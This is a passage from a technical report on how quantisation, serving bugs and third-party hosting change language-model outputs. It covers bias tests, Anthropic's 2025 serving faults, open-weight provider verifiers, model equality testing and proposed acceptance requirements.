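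The judges also disagree about the level. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 85% of a sample of 160 replies, while Qwen3-8B's labels were uncorrelated with those of either. Some labels look wrong. One prompt was a request, in Spanish, for a speech praising the dedication of colleagues, some of them from Bolivia and Ecuador. The "1-bit" copy praised the Bolivian and Ecuadorian colleagues for their dedication, creativity and team spirit, and the judges labelled this a stereotype.

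Ferrara's results therefore support the claim that refusal and multiple-choice tests can miss stereotypes in open-ended replies. They don't show how many of those stereotypes quantisation caused. If the original model also produces them, switching to a 16-bit model won't solve the problem, and the developer needs to test every version with open-ended prompts.

### What a precision label leaves out

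In the article, Ferrara writes that precision labels understate how much developers have compressed a model, by a factor of 3 to 14. In his paper, however, he divided the total size of each file's weights by the number of weights and found more bits per weight than the labels suggested, so the models were less compressed than advertised.

| Copy | Label | Measured bits per weight | Excess over label | Reduction from 16 bits |
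|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4-bit | 5.235 | 31% | 3.1 times |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2-bit | 2.789 | 39% | 5.7 times |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1-bit | 1.128 | 13% | 14.2 times |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4-bit | 4.901 | 23% | 3.3 times |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2-bit | 2.220 | 11% | 7.2 times |

The factor of 3 to 14 in the last column is the reduction from 16 bits. In the paper, the error in the labels is 11% to 40%, in the opposite direction from the article's claim.

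The labels are still misleading. Both "2-bit" files keep some parts at higher precision, but the Qwen file uses about a quarter more bits per weight than the Gemma file. The measured average also doesn't show how the bits are distributed. In the Qwen file, one large set of layers has 2.14 bits per weight, the attention weights have 3.55, and the final layer, which produces the logits, has 4.53.

### Gradual change or a threshold

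*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) tested three models both as 16-bit originals and as quantised copies. Each version answered 12,148 of the BBQ questions that have no determinable answer, five times each at temperature 0.3. The paper then took the questions on which the original never gave a stereotyped answer and counted, for each quantised copy, how many drew at least one.

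| Questions with new stereotyped answers | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

The counts partly reflect random sampling. The 16-bit figure is zero by definition, but rerunning the original models with new seeds would probably produce a few stereotyped answers too. But sampling is unlikely to explain much of the 3-bit result, because for almost all questions the original models gave a stereotyped answer either every time or never.

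Rath and Maliakkal describe the pattern as a gradual response to compression, and they also suggest a critical threshold between 4 and 3 bits. The two descriptions are compatible. In Ferrara's mathematical model, an answer flips when rounding noise exceeds the margin by which the model preferred it, with probability

*P*(flip) = Φ(−*m* / *σ*)

where *m* is the margin, *σ* the typical size of the noise and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the margin is three times the noise at 4 bits. The chance of a flip is then 0.13%. Removing one bit roughly doubles the noise, so the margin is only 1.5 times as large and the chance rises to 6.7%. The formula has no threshold in it, but a developer who had tested only the 8-bit and 4-bit copies would be surprised by the 3-bit one.

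At 3 bits, the changes no longer cancelled out, and the share of stereotyped answers across the three models rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. As with refusals, a quality score was a poor guide to the size of the problem. Perplexity rose less for Mistral-7B (10.2%) than for Qwen2.5-7B (27.5%), but Mistral's share of new stereotyped answers was about three times as high.

### When "unknown" is one of the answers

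In Rath and Maliakkal's tests, the models chose "unknown" less often as precision fell, from 76.4% of answers at 16 bits to 63.1% at 3 bits. Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) often found the reverse in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, which tested 50 quantised versions of ten small models on BBQ. Of the 26 versions that gave fewer biased answers than the original model, 20 also chose "unknown" more often on questions whose text gives the answer.

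Quantising both the weights and activations of SmolLM2-1.7B to 8 bits reduced its rate of biased answers by 15.1 percentage points. But its rate of wrong "unknown" answers rose by 16.0 points, and its accuracy barely changed. An evaluator who looked only at biased answers would have concluded that quantisation made the model fairer.

The change in bias also depended on how the instructions were worded. Paxton and colleagues used five versions, and for 36 of the 50 copies, bias rose with some versions and fell with others.

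The method used to determine a model's answer can have an even larger effect. Hua and colleagues compared the average token probability of each written-out answer on BBQ, and "unknown" almost never had the highest. Rath and Maliakkal asked for a single letter, and their models usually chose the one for "unknown". Both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B, so the difference probably comes at least partly from the method.

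### A bias requirement for a quantised copy

These studies had no written requirement to test against either. One such as "The copy's average bias score shall not rise by more than 2 points" would accept the invented copy above, despite its 12-point rise for group A. Someone who cares only about the total number of stereotyped answers could reasonably accept that copy as well. But if the product screens job applicants, the people in group A are worse off, and a better result for group B doesn't compensate them. A more useful requirement might read:

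"For each listed group and in each supported language, the 4-bit file with the stated checksum shall give stereotyped replies to no more than 5% of the agreed open-ended prompts. It shall also give stereotyped replies to no more than 5% of the prompts that the 16-bit original answered without a stereotype."

Without the first limit, a copy could pass by being no more biased than a very biased original. QuantiBias has this weakness, since a model passes Ferrara's test if its open-ended rate doesn't rise with compression. A model with a constant rate of 25% would therefore pass. The last limit covers individual prompts, including those whose changes cancel out within a group.

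The language matters because, when Claude scored Qwen3.6-27B, compression made stereotypes more common in Russian, Japanese and Chinese but not in English or German. The developer also has to name the judge and the sampling settings, and say whether the model reasons before it answers. Reasoning roughly halved the rate of stereotypes for Qwen3.6-27B but made little difference for Gemma-4-31B.

Setting limits for separate groups requires many more prompts. By the formula in the previous section, with 20% churn and a 5-point margin, a copy with no true shift needs about 500 prompts per group to have an 80% chance of passing. With the 64 questions about short people, the smallest margin that would work on the same terms is about 14 points. If there are 20 groups and their results are independent, a copy with an 80% chance of passing each comparison has about a 1% chance of passing all of them.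 Raising the overall chance to 80% takes about 1,240 prompts per group, or nearly 25,000 in each language. A developer who can't run that many prompts could list fewer groups, chosen for the product's intended use, but would have to choose them before seeing any results.

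## The faults in serving Claude in August and September 2025

A developer can make a model's replies worse without changing its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a run of poor replies from Claude models to three faults in the systems that served them. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own service or through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The company aims for the same quality on all of them and says it has "strict equivalence standards", but doesn't say how large a difference would violate them.

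| Fault | Models | Where | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's service, Bedrock, Vertex AI | 5 August to 16 September (Bedrock: 18 September) |
| Out-of-place characters | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's service, on TPUs | 25 to 28 August (Sonnet 4: 2 September) |
| Most probable token dropped | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's service, on TPUs | 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Opus 3: 12 September) |

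Anthropic gives the share of affected requests only for the routing fault. It doesn't publish a score for how much any of the three faults worsened the replies, so the size of the change in behaviour is largely unknown.

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming million-token context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. These servers gave worse replies to shorter prompts, though Anthropic doesn't explain why. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short prompts to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The share of requests affected peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

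About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect that many people because programmers send many requests. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

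The requests weren't independent. Once a request had reached the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too, so some users got many poor replies in a row while others had no trouble. Testing each group of servers separately might not have found anything wrong, because the fault was in which requests each group received.

### Thai characters in English replies

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own service. An optimisation for speeding up text generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A reply to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

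The programmer Simon Willison quoted an early notice from Anthropic that dated the problem with Opus 4.1 from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August, a period of 56.5 hours. Anthropic rolled back the change everywhere on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The test should catch Thai script in an English reply but can't catch a wrong English word.

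### How the most probable token disappeared

The token-selection fault began with an older problem. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Claude normally draws each token from a top-p set, usually with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999. Anthropic splits each model across tens of chips or more, so finding the most probable tokens means comparing values between chips.

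The fault came from mixing two number formats. The models computed token probabilities in BF16, but part of the TPU works natively in FP32. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, could speed up the program by doing some steps in FP32, and its default settings allowed this. Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token therefore used numbers that had been rounded differently.

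For example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4013, which rounds to 0.4004 in BF16. One step finds the highest probability in FP32, which is 0.4013. The next step keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least 0.4013, so it discards the most likely token. Both steps would have kept the token if they had used BF16, so the extra precision in one step caused the error.

Anthropic patched the software for temperature zero. After tracing the problem to the mixed formats, it deployed a rewrite of the sampling code in August 2025 and removed the patch, which it believed it no longer needed. Its post dates the deployment to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another.

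Removing the patch exposed a separate bug in an operation called approximate top-k, which is faster than exact top-k but accepts some mistakes among the less probable tokens. A simple version splits the vocabulary into groups and keeps only the leader of each:

| Illustration: group | Probabilities | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.05 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.04 |

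The exact top three probabilities are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, but this method returns 0.04 instead of 0.10. It can't drop the most probable token, because that token always ranks first in its own group. The approximation is harmless for most purposes as long as that holds.

A compiler bug on Anthropic's TPUs caused the approximate top-k operation to return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could drop the most probable token. The December patch had been masking this bug, presumably because it kept that token regardless of what would otherwise have removed it.

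Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. Compilers often merge neighbouring operations and plan the work around the size of the data, which would explain why the batch size and the surrounding code mattered. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools to find the fault might make it disappear.

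Rounding differences like those in the Feynman test usually swap two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, whereas this fault could remove a token whose probability was 95%. In the two-token example from the first section, dropping the refusing token would raise the chance of complying from 4.7% to 100%. Anthropic's post describes lower quality and doesn't mention any effect on refusals.

Anthropic confirmed the fault only in Haiku 3.5. On 9 September, its *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, also listed Sonnet 4 as affected, but the company reported in its post-mortem eight days later that engineers could not reproduce the fault on that model. They rolled back the change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution.

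Anthropic then switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use, and moved some more operations to FP32, so the repaired service was, strictly speaking, another new configuration. The fix can slightly change which tokens fall inside the top-p threshold, and the company says a few users may benefit from choosing a new top-p value.

### Why the tests missed the faults

Before a change reaches everyone, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, makes spot checks and deploys to a small group first. It says these evaluations didn't detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that marks only the final answer wouldn't penalise an odd word earlier in the reply. Deploying to a small group may also never produce the batch sizes that trigger a fault.

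A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect in an average score. If the routing fault lowered accuracy on affected requests from 90% to 80%, the average would fall by 0.08 points when 0.8% of requests were affected, and by 1.6 points at the 16% peak. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a score near 90% by about 1 point. An evaluator would need about 870,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.08-point drop.

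User reports were hard to interpret because each fault had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, especially when users hadn't submitted them as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. On 9 September, 35 days after the routing fault began, it published its status notice describing the fault.

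Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also promised tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. Continuous testing in production is the change most likely to catch a routing fault, because the test prompts go through the same routing as users' prompts. The post doesn't say how often the tests run or what result would make Anthropic withdraw a change.

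### OpenAI's investigation of Codex

OpenAI ran a similar investigation a few weeks later, after users complained that Codex, its programming assistant, had got worse. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team had found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. When the team ran evaluations on each type of hardware, it noticed slightly worse results on some older machines and removed those machines from service.

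The team also found a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens a model can choose so that its output follows a set format. The bug made the model produce sequences it normally wouldn't, and some replies switched language mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The causes were different, but the symptom resembles the Thai characters in Claude's replies, so a test for unexpected characters could help both companies.

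OpenAI made it possible to trace a user's complaint to the exact hardware that produced the reply. It also moved all its staff to the set-up customers used, which removes one difference between the tested and deployed configurations. Tibo gives no scores for the older machines, so it isn't clear how much worse they performed or how large a difference OpenAI would have accepted.

### A requirement to match a reference

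Neither company's post cites a numerical limit on how far one platform may differ from another. A requirement that could have caught the token-selection fault might read:

"On every hardware platform, each token the service returns at temperature 1 and top-p 0.99 shall be one that the reference implementation could have chosen after the same text with top-p raised to 0.995. The operator shall check this continuously, on at least 3,000 requests a day for each model and platform. Each of these requests shall start a new session and go through the same routing and batches as customers' requests."

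The reference implementation is a slower, simpler version of the same model that uses exact top-k. It reads the finished reply and calculates which tokens were possible at each position, given the text the service had produced before it, so one unusual token doesn't make everything after it count as an error. The difference between 0.99 and 0.995 allows for rounding.

Where the reference gives its top token a probability of at least 99.5%, only that token is allowed, even at temperature 1. If the service drops it, the output fails the check. A stray Thai token also fails, because the reference would give it almost no probability. When two tokens are nearly tied, either passes, because the reference allows both. The check can't catch every dropped token, though. If the two leading tokens have probabilities of 60% and 30%, the second is a legitimate choice whether or not the first was available.

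At temperature zero the reference allows only one token, so this tolerance doesn't work. The requirement could instead accept any token whose logit is within, say, 0.2 of the reference's highest. Cooper and colleagues reported median gaps of 4 to 19 between the top two logits, so most cases of a dropped token would probably fail this test by a wide margin.

The right tolerance depends on the number format, because rounding errors build up from layer to layer. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, compare a served model's internal values with those of a trusted implementation, and scale the difference by the error that the trusted version makes at low precision. One way to write such a ratio is

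*r* = ‖*X*ₛ − *Y*‖ / ‖*X*ᵣ − *Y*‖

where *X*ₛ is the served version's low-precision output, *X*ᵣ the reference's low-precision output and *Y* the reference's output in FP32. If the reference is off by 0.10 and the served version by 0.12, the ratio is 1.2, which rounding could explain. If the served version is off by 0.60, the ratio is 6 and something else is probably wrong. In tests on 17 real faults, correct components stayed well below 1.5 in both BF16 and an 8-bit format, while faulty ones ranged from 3.1 to 1,093.

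That separation is wide, although 17 faults is a small sample. This kind of comparison also helps find the cause of a fault. Gu and colleagues describe a bug in vLLM that lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on one benchmark by nearly 30% and took developers three months to trace. Their system, which costs less than $30 per diagnosis, identified the faulty component on its first attempt 80% of the time.

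Comparing internal values would not be enough to catch Anthropic's token-selection fault, because the logits could match and the service could still drop the top token afterwards. Recording those values might also make the fault disappear, as the debugging tools did. Checking finished replies avoids both problems.

The rarer the fault, the more requests the operator has to check to find it. The table uses the shares from the routing fault and assumes that every affected reply contains at least one token that fails the check.

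| Share of requests affected | Requests for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 16% (worst hour) | 18 |
| 0.8% (first weeks) | 373 |
| 0.18% (Bedrock's peak) | 1,663 |
| 0.0004% (upper limit on Vertex AI) | about 749,000 |

With 3,000 requests a day, the operator would probably have caught the 5 August fault on Anthropic's own service, but not on Vertex AI. Each request would need a new session, because sticky routing would probably send most requests in a single conversation to the same type of server.

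False alarms would limit how strict the check could be. At 500 tokens a reply, 3,000 requests a day produce 1.5 million tokens, so if rounding errors broke the rule once in a million tokens, they would cause one or two false alarms a day. The operator would have to measure that rate on a server known to work before deciding how many mismatches justify withdrawing a change.

### Faults that a matching token can't reveal

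Comparing a model with a reference version can't detect a mistake that both share. If both use the same wrong prompt template, they will give the same poor reply. The test prompts also have to resemble real use, including long conversations, because short questions won't reveal a fault that appears only after 100,000 tokens.

Changes to the product around the model can be just as hard to detect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three such changes. In March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. Later that month, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. In April, the company added an instruction to keep replies short, and the score on one evaluation fell by 3%.

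The part of the system that runs the models worked correctly throughout. A reference implementation given the same shortened history and the same instruction would have allowed the same tokens, so all three changes would have met the requirement above. Anthropic's evaluations also failed to reproduce the problems at first. The company now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, and has said more of its staff will use the version that customers get.

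## One open-weight model served by many companies

Anthropic and OpenAI could repair the faults described above because they ran the affected services. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and any company with enough hardware can sell access to the model. Each provider chooses its own serving software, number format and limits, so customers may use a different configuration from the one that produced the developer's published scores.

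Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is known for its use of tools. In a tool call, the model outputs a request for the surrounding software to run a function, such as a web search. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) reports that K2 performed inconsistently across providers and that customers had no easy way to check for this. The company therefore released an open-source test, the K2 Vendor Verifier.

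### What the Kimi K2 verifier measures

The verifier sends a provider a fixed set of conversations and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. According to EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit with its own version of the test, the main measure is whether the model calls a tool on the same requests. If both services call a tool on *B* requests, only the provider's on *V* and only Moonshot's on *M*, the score is

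F1 = 2*B* / (2*B* + *V* + *M*)

The verifier also checks whether each call is valid, meaning it fits the schema, which describes the available functions and the arguments they accept.

An engineer ran the test on K2 with vLLM and described the results in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. Each column covers about 4,000 requests.

| | Moonshot's service | vLLM, first run | vLLM, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
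| Tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Invalid calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |

The engineer found three faults, none of which involved rounding. The most damaging was in the prompt template, which turns a conversation into the text the model reads. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the template options that the model's files explicitly declared, so it dropped the option that adds the marker that starts the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. The engineer located this fault by building the prompt separately and sending the finished text to vLLM, after which most of the failures disappeared.

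vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed that list, brackets included, into the prompt. Finally, some conversations contained tool calls that another system had labelled in a different style. K2 sometimes imitated the unfamiliar labels, and vLLM then discarded the whole call because it couldn't read them.

After the repairs, vLLM made slightly more tool calls than Moonshot's service, and not always on the same requests. Its F1 score against the official service was 83.6%. The published precision and recall imply that vLLM called a tool on about 240 requests where the official service didn't, and didn't call one on about 190 where the official service did. The share of requests with a tool call was therefore only about 1 percentage point higher for vLLM, but the two disagreed on about 11% of requests. Some of this disagreement may be ordinary variation, since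 Moonshot's standard and "Turbo" services also made different numbers of calls (1,286 and 1,301). Scoring two runs of the official service against each other would show how much.

The remaining invalid calls occurred when K2 called a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which constrains sampling to the tools on offer. The service also relabels old tool calls before the model reads them. A provider could therefore run the published weights perfectly and still fall short of the official service, because part of what Moonshot tested was not in the weights.

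### The newer Kimi verifier

Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside its K2.6 model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that wrong sampling settings caused a significant share of the odd scores users had reported. The company now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own service when the model reasons before answering.

The new verifier first checks that a provider enforces such settings too. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes requests with forbidden values, which the provider must reject. For Claude Opus 4.7, OpenRouter describes silently ignoring the value instead. Rejection is more informative because the customer learns that the setting had no effect.

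The next five benchmarks cover text in images, other visual questions, competition mathematics, tool calls and programming. Moonshot includes the mathematics because long answers expose cache faults and quantisation losses that may not show up in short ones. A full run took about 15 hours on 16 GPUs. The programming test isn't public, since it depends on a separate sandbox.

Moonshot also gives providers early access to models so they can test their systems before release, and it promises a public leaderboard. Its announcement gives scores for its own service (such as 98.4% on the mathematics test) but none for other providers, and it sets no pass mark for the benchmarks. None of the checks measures refusals, so a provider could pass them all with a copy that complies with harmful requests more often than the original.

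### gpt-oss on eleven services

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Within days, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had compared the providers selling it. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) records the results for AIME 2025, a set of 30 mathematics problems that each service attempted 32 times. The table gives median scores for a selection of providers. Its last column comes from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, which uses different tests and gives each result as a percentage of a reference deployment's result.

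| Provider | AIME, 15 August 2025 | AIME, 20 August 2025 | Accuracy index, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% | 78% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed | not listed |

Azure's median run solved four fewer problems than the leaders'. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. Azure's score rose to 93.3% after the company fixed this. Willison found no explanation for Amazon's result. Durner notes in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Amazon also trailed the leader by 6.3 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

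By late 2026, Amazon had the highest score in the index and Together AI had one of the lowest. The tests differ, so the columns don't measure how much either service changed. Still, a good result from one month is weak evidence of how a provider will perform a year later.

Artificial Analysis launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index in August 2026 with three equally weighted tests: tool calls, hard academic questions and long documents. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the reference deployment's hardware, software version, number formats and launch settings. Most published scores come with less detail. A provider counts as matching the reference if the 95% confidence interval for its score includes 100%. This rule favours noisy results, because a wide interval is more likely to include 100%.

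The combined score can also hide a serious weakness. Some gpt-oss services scored 22% on the tool-call test, compared with 37% for the reference. If one of these services matched the reference on the other two tests, its combined score would be about 86%, even though its tool-call accuracy was 40% lower than the reference's.

### Quantisation and the other causes

Customers often suspect quantisation when a provider's copy performs badly, but most of the confirmed causes here are something else.

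| Cause | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template and message handling | Kimi K2 on vLLM | 218 valid tool calls instead of 1,286 |
| Old software that ignored a setting | gpt-oss on Azure | 80.0% instead of 93.3% on AIME |
| Handling of tool calls | gpt-oss on some services | 22% instead of 37% on the tool test |
| Limit on reply length | GLM-5.2, another open-weight model | half the reference score or less on the academic questions |
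| Compression, probably | gpt-oss on CompactifAI | 36.7% instead of 93.3% on AIME |

The last cause is marked "probably" because Willison inferred it from a press release in which CompactifAI advertised highly compressed models and claimed that they kept their original accuracy.

Some of these models were originally released in four-bit formats, as DeepSeek-V4's expert layers were. OpenAI published gpt-oss's expert-layer weights only in MXFP4, according to its *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, and Moonshot AI's model documentation, *Kimi K2.6*, describes weights in INT4. A provider that advertises "4-bit" may therefore be serving exactly what the developer released. To measure the effect of further quantisation, a tester has to run the original and the further quantised weights with the same template, software and settings, which a customer who sees only the replies can't do.

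### Model equality testing

Customers can test whether a provider's replies differ from those of the published weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical method for doing this. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, to a trusted copy of the model and to the provider's endpoint (the address that receives requests), then checks whether both sets of replies could have come from the same probability distribution.

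This needs a kernel, which is a rule for scoring how similar two replies are. The team's preferred kernel counts the positions at which two replies to a prompt have the same token. If *k* is that count divided by the maximum length, the distance between the two sources is

*D* = mean *k*(reference, reference) + mean *k*(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × mean *k*(reference, endpoint)

Suppose two replies from the reference match at 20% of positions on average, two replies from the endpoint match at 24%, and a reply from the reference matches one from the endpoint at 20%. The distance is 0.20 + 0.24 − (2 × 0.20) = 0.04. If the sources were identical, the three averages would differ only by chance, and the distance would be about zero.

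To judge whether a distance of 0.04 could be due to chance, the tester pools the replies, then repeatedly relabels them at random as "reference" or "endpoint" and recalculates the distance. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester rejects, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the two distributions of replies are the same. This test compares the whole range of replies users might receive, unlike a benchmark with greedy decoding, and nobody has to mark them.

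In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test detected quantised or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. (Watermarking biases the choice of tokens so that software can later recognise the text.) The test was much worse at telling a 16-bit copy from a 32-bit one.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies serving four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. They flagged 11: all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One Perplexity endpoint was about as far from the Llama weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different company's model. The endpoint's replies varied less than the reference's, which would happen if the service sampled at a lower temperature,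 though the test can't identify the cause.

Only two of the nine companies had disclosed a change that could alter replies. One of them, Together AI, reported quantisation, and all its endpoints passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, but states that he did the work in his Stanford role and that the company saw none of it before publication.

A detected difference may be harmless. A watermark, for example, can change the wording of every reply while leaving the answers correct. On a set of coding problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the statistical distance separating two sets of outputs and the gap in their accuracy (*R*² = 0.39).

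A test can also miss a harmful difference. If a fault affects 1 reply in 1,000, a test with 250 replies has a 22% chance of including at least one faulty reply, and one such reply would barely change the average. The main test asked models to continue Wikipedia passages, so it would probably miss a copy that differed only in how often it refused harmful requests.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) combines the equality test with LLMmap, a method for identifying the model behind an endpoint, to examine unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. Both methods pointed to discrepancies in what one service sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5. According to the paper, passing the equality test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the replies in the sample. The index from Artificial Analysis instead measures how much accuracy a customer loses.

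### Who sets the requirement

The developer knows best how the model should run and can publish reference settings and an acceptance test. OpenAI's guide for gpt-oss has the clearest pass mark of the cases so far. A provider's system should produce no invalid requests and score above 90% on two measures of tool calling, pass@k and pass^k. Pass@k counts a task as passed if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, while pass^k requires all of them to succeed. With five attempts per task, a system with a 97% chance of success on each attempt would score about 86% on pass^k and fail.

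OpenAI describes this as a basic check that doesn't guarantee accuracy, and recommends also running mathematics, science and health benchmarks. It asks that results on those benchmarks be "similar" to its own but gives no margin. The guide doesn't ask providers to test refusals. A provider doesn't have to run a developer's tests unless the licence requires it.

The provider controls the deployed configuration and is the only party that can describe it fully. It can also run checks that customers can't. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* lists prompt formatting, tool calling and numerical precision among the company's tests, and describes comparing the next-token probabilities of quantised and reference models. A useful disclosure would cover the template, software version, sampling defaults and token limits as well as precision. Precision labels can mislead, and "MXFP4" would have been a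 correct label for Azure's service even while it was ignoring the reasoning setting.

Providers have a reasonable case for selling a modified build. A customer who sorts emails may prefer a fast, cheap model to one that solves competition mathematics, and open weights exist partly so that people can adapt them. DeepInfra sold two versions of gpt-oss-120b under separate labels. An earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' index, *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*, listed the standard version with a score of 97% and a speed of 45 tokens a second, and "Turbo" with a score of 84% and a speed of 180. Customers who see both figures can choose for themselves, but those who see only the name "Turbo" learn that the version is faster, not that it scores lower.

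This argument works less well for safety. A customer can accept weaker mathematical performance for itself, but the people harmed by a copy that refuses fewer harmful requests may never have seen the disclosure. A provider that sells a modified build under the developer's model name also invites customers to rely on the developer's safety results, so it needs to test refusals on that build or make clear that the results don't apply.

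The buyer knows what the model is for, and can put the limits that matter into a contract:

"The provider shall serve the named weights. The served model shall score at least 95% of the agreed reference deployment's result on each of the three agreed tests, and its rate of compliance with the agreed harmful prompts shall be no more than 3 percentage points above the reference's. The provider shall disclose its number formats, prompt template, software version, sampling defaults and token limits, and give 30 days' notice of any change. The buyer may repeat the tests at any time through an ordinary customer account."

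In the late-2026 index, 10 of the 15 providers of gpt-oss-120b had a combined score of at least 95%, though some of them might fail an individual test. The contract has to name the reference because Moonshot's service, with its Enforcer, is a stricter standard than the bare weights. Testing through an ordinary account makes it harder for a provider to reserve a better build for the test. The notice period would have delayed Azure's repair by a month, so the buyer could allow immediate repairs if the provider reports them the same day and reruns the tests.

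## Helicopter models moved to a flight computer

Companies that sell access to an open-weight model mostly decide for themselves how closely to match the developer's own service. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, has to convince a regulator before its software can be used in flight, and its argument has to cover the onboard computer as well as the one used to train the model.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace research centre ONERA, set out such an argument for two helicopter models in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*. One model estimates the aircraft's weight in flight from 20 inputs at each of 16 points in time. The other estimates loads, the forces on the aircraft's structure. Both were trained in Keras, a widely used framework, and use FP32.

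These models are much easier to compare across computers than chatbots are, because each returns a number without sampling, and a small rounding error usually changes that number only slightly.

### Two V-shaped cycles

Engineers often draw the development of aircraft software as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through design to code, and the right arm runs back up through the tests for each stage. A model that learns from data needs two Vs, which together form a W. In the first, developers collect data, train the model and test it. In the second, they convert the model to run on the target computer and test it again.

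Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, trace the W-shaped process to a 2020 report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software. They also call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after a model moves from the development environment to the operational one.

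A model description links the two cycles. It lists every operation in the network, the order in which data passes through them, and the trained weights. It leaves out anything that matters only in training, such as the learning rate. Programmers build the onboard version from this description, so it must be unambiguous.

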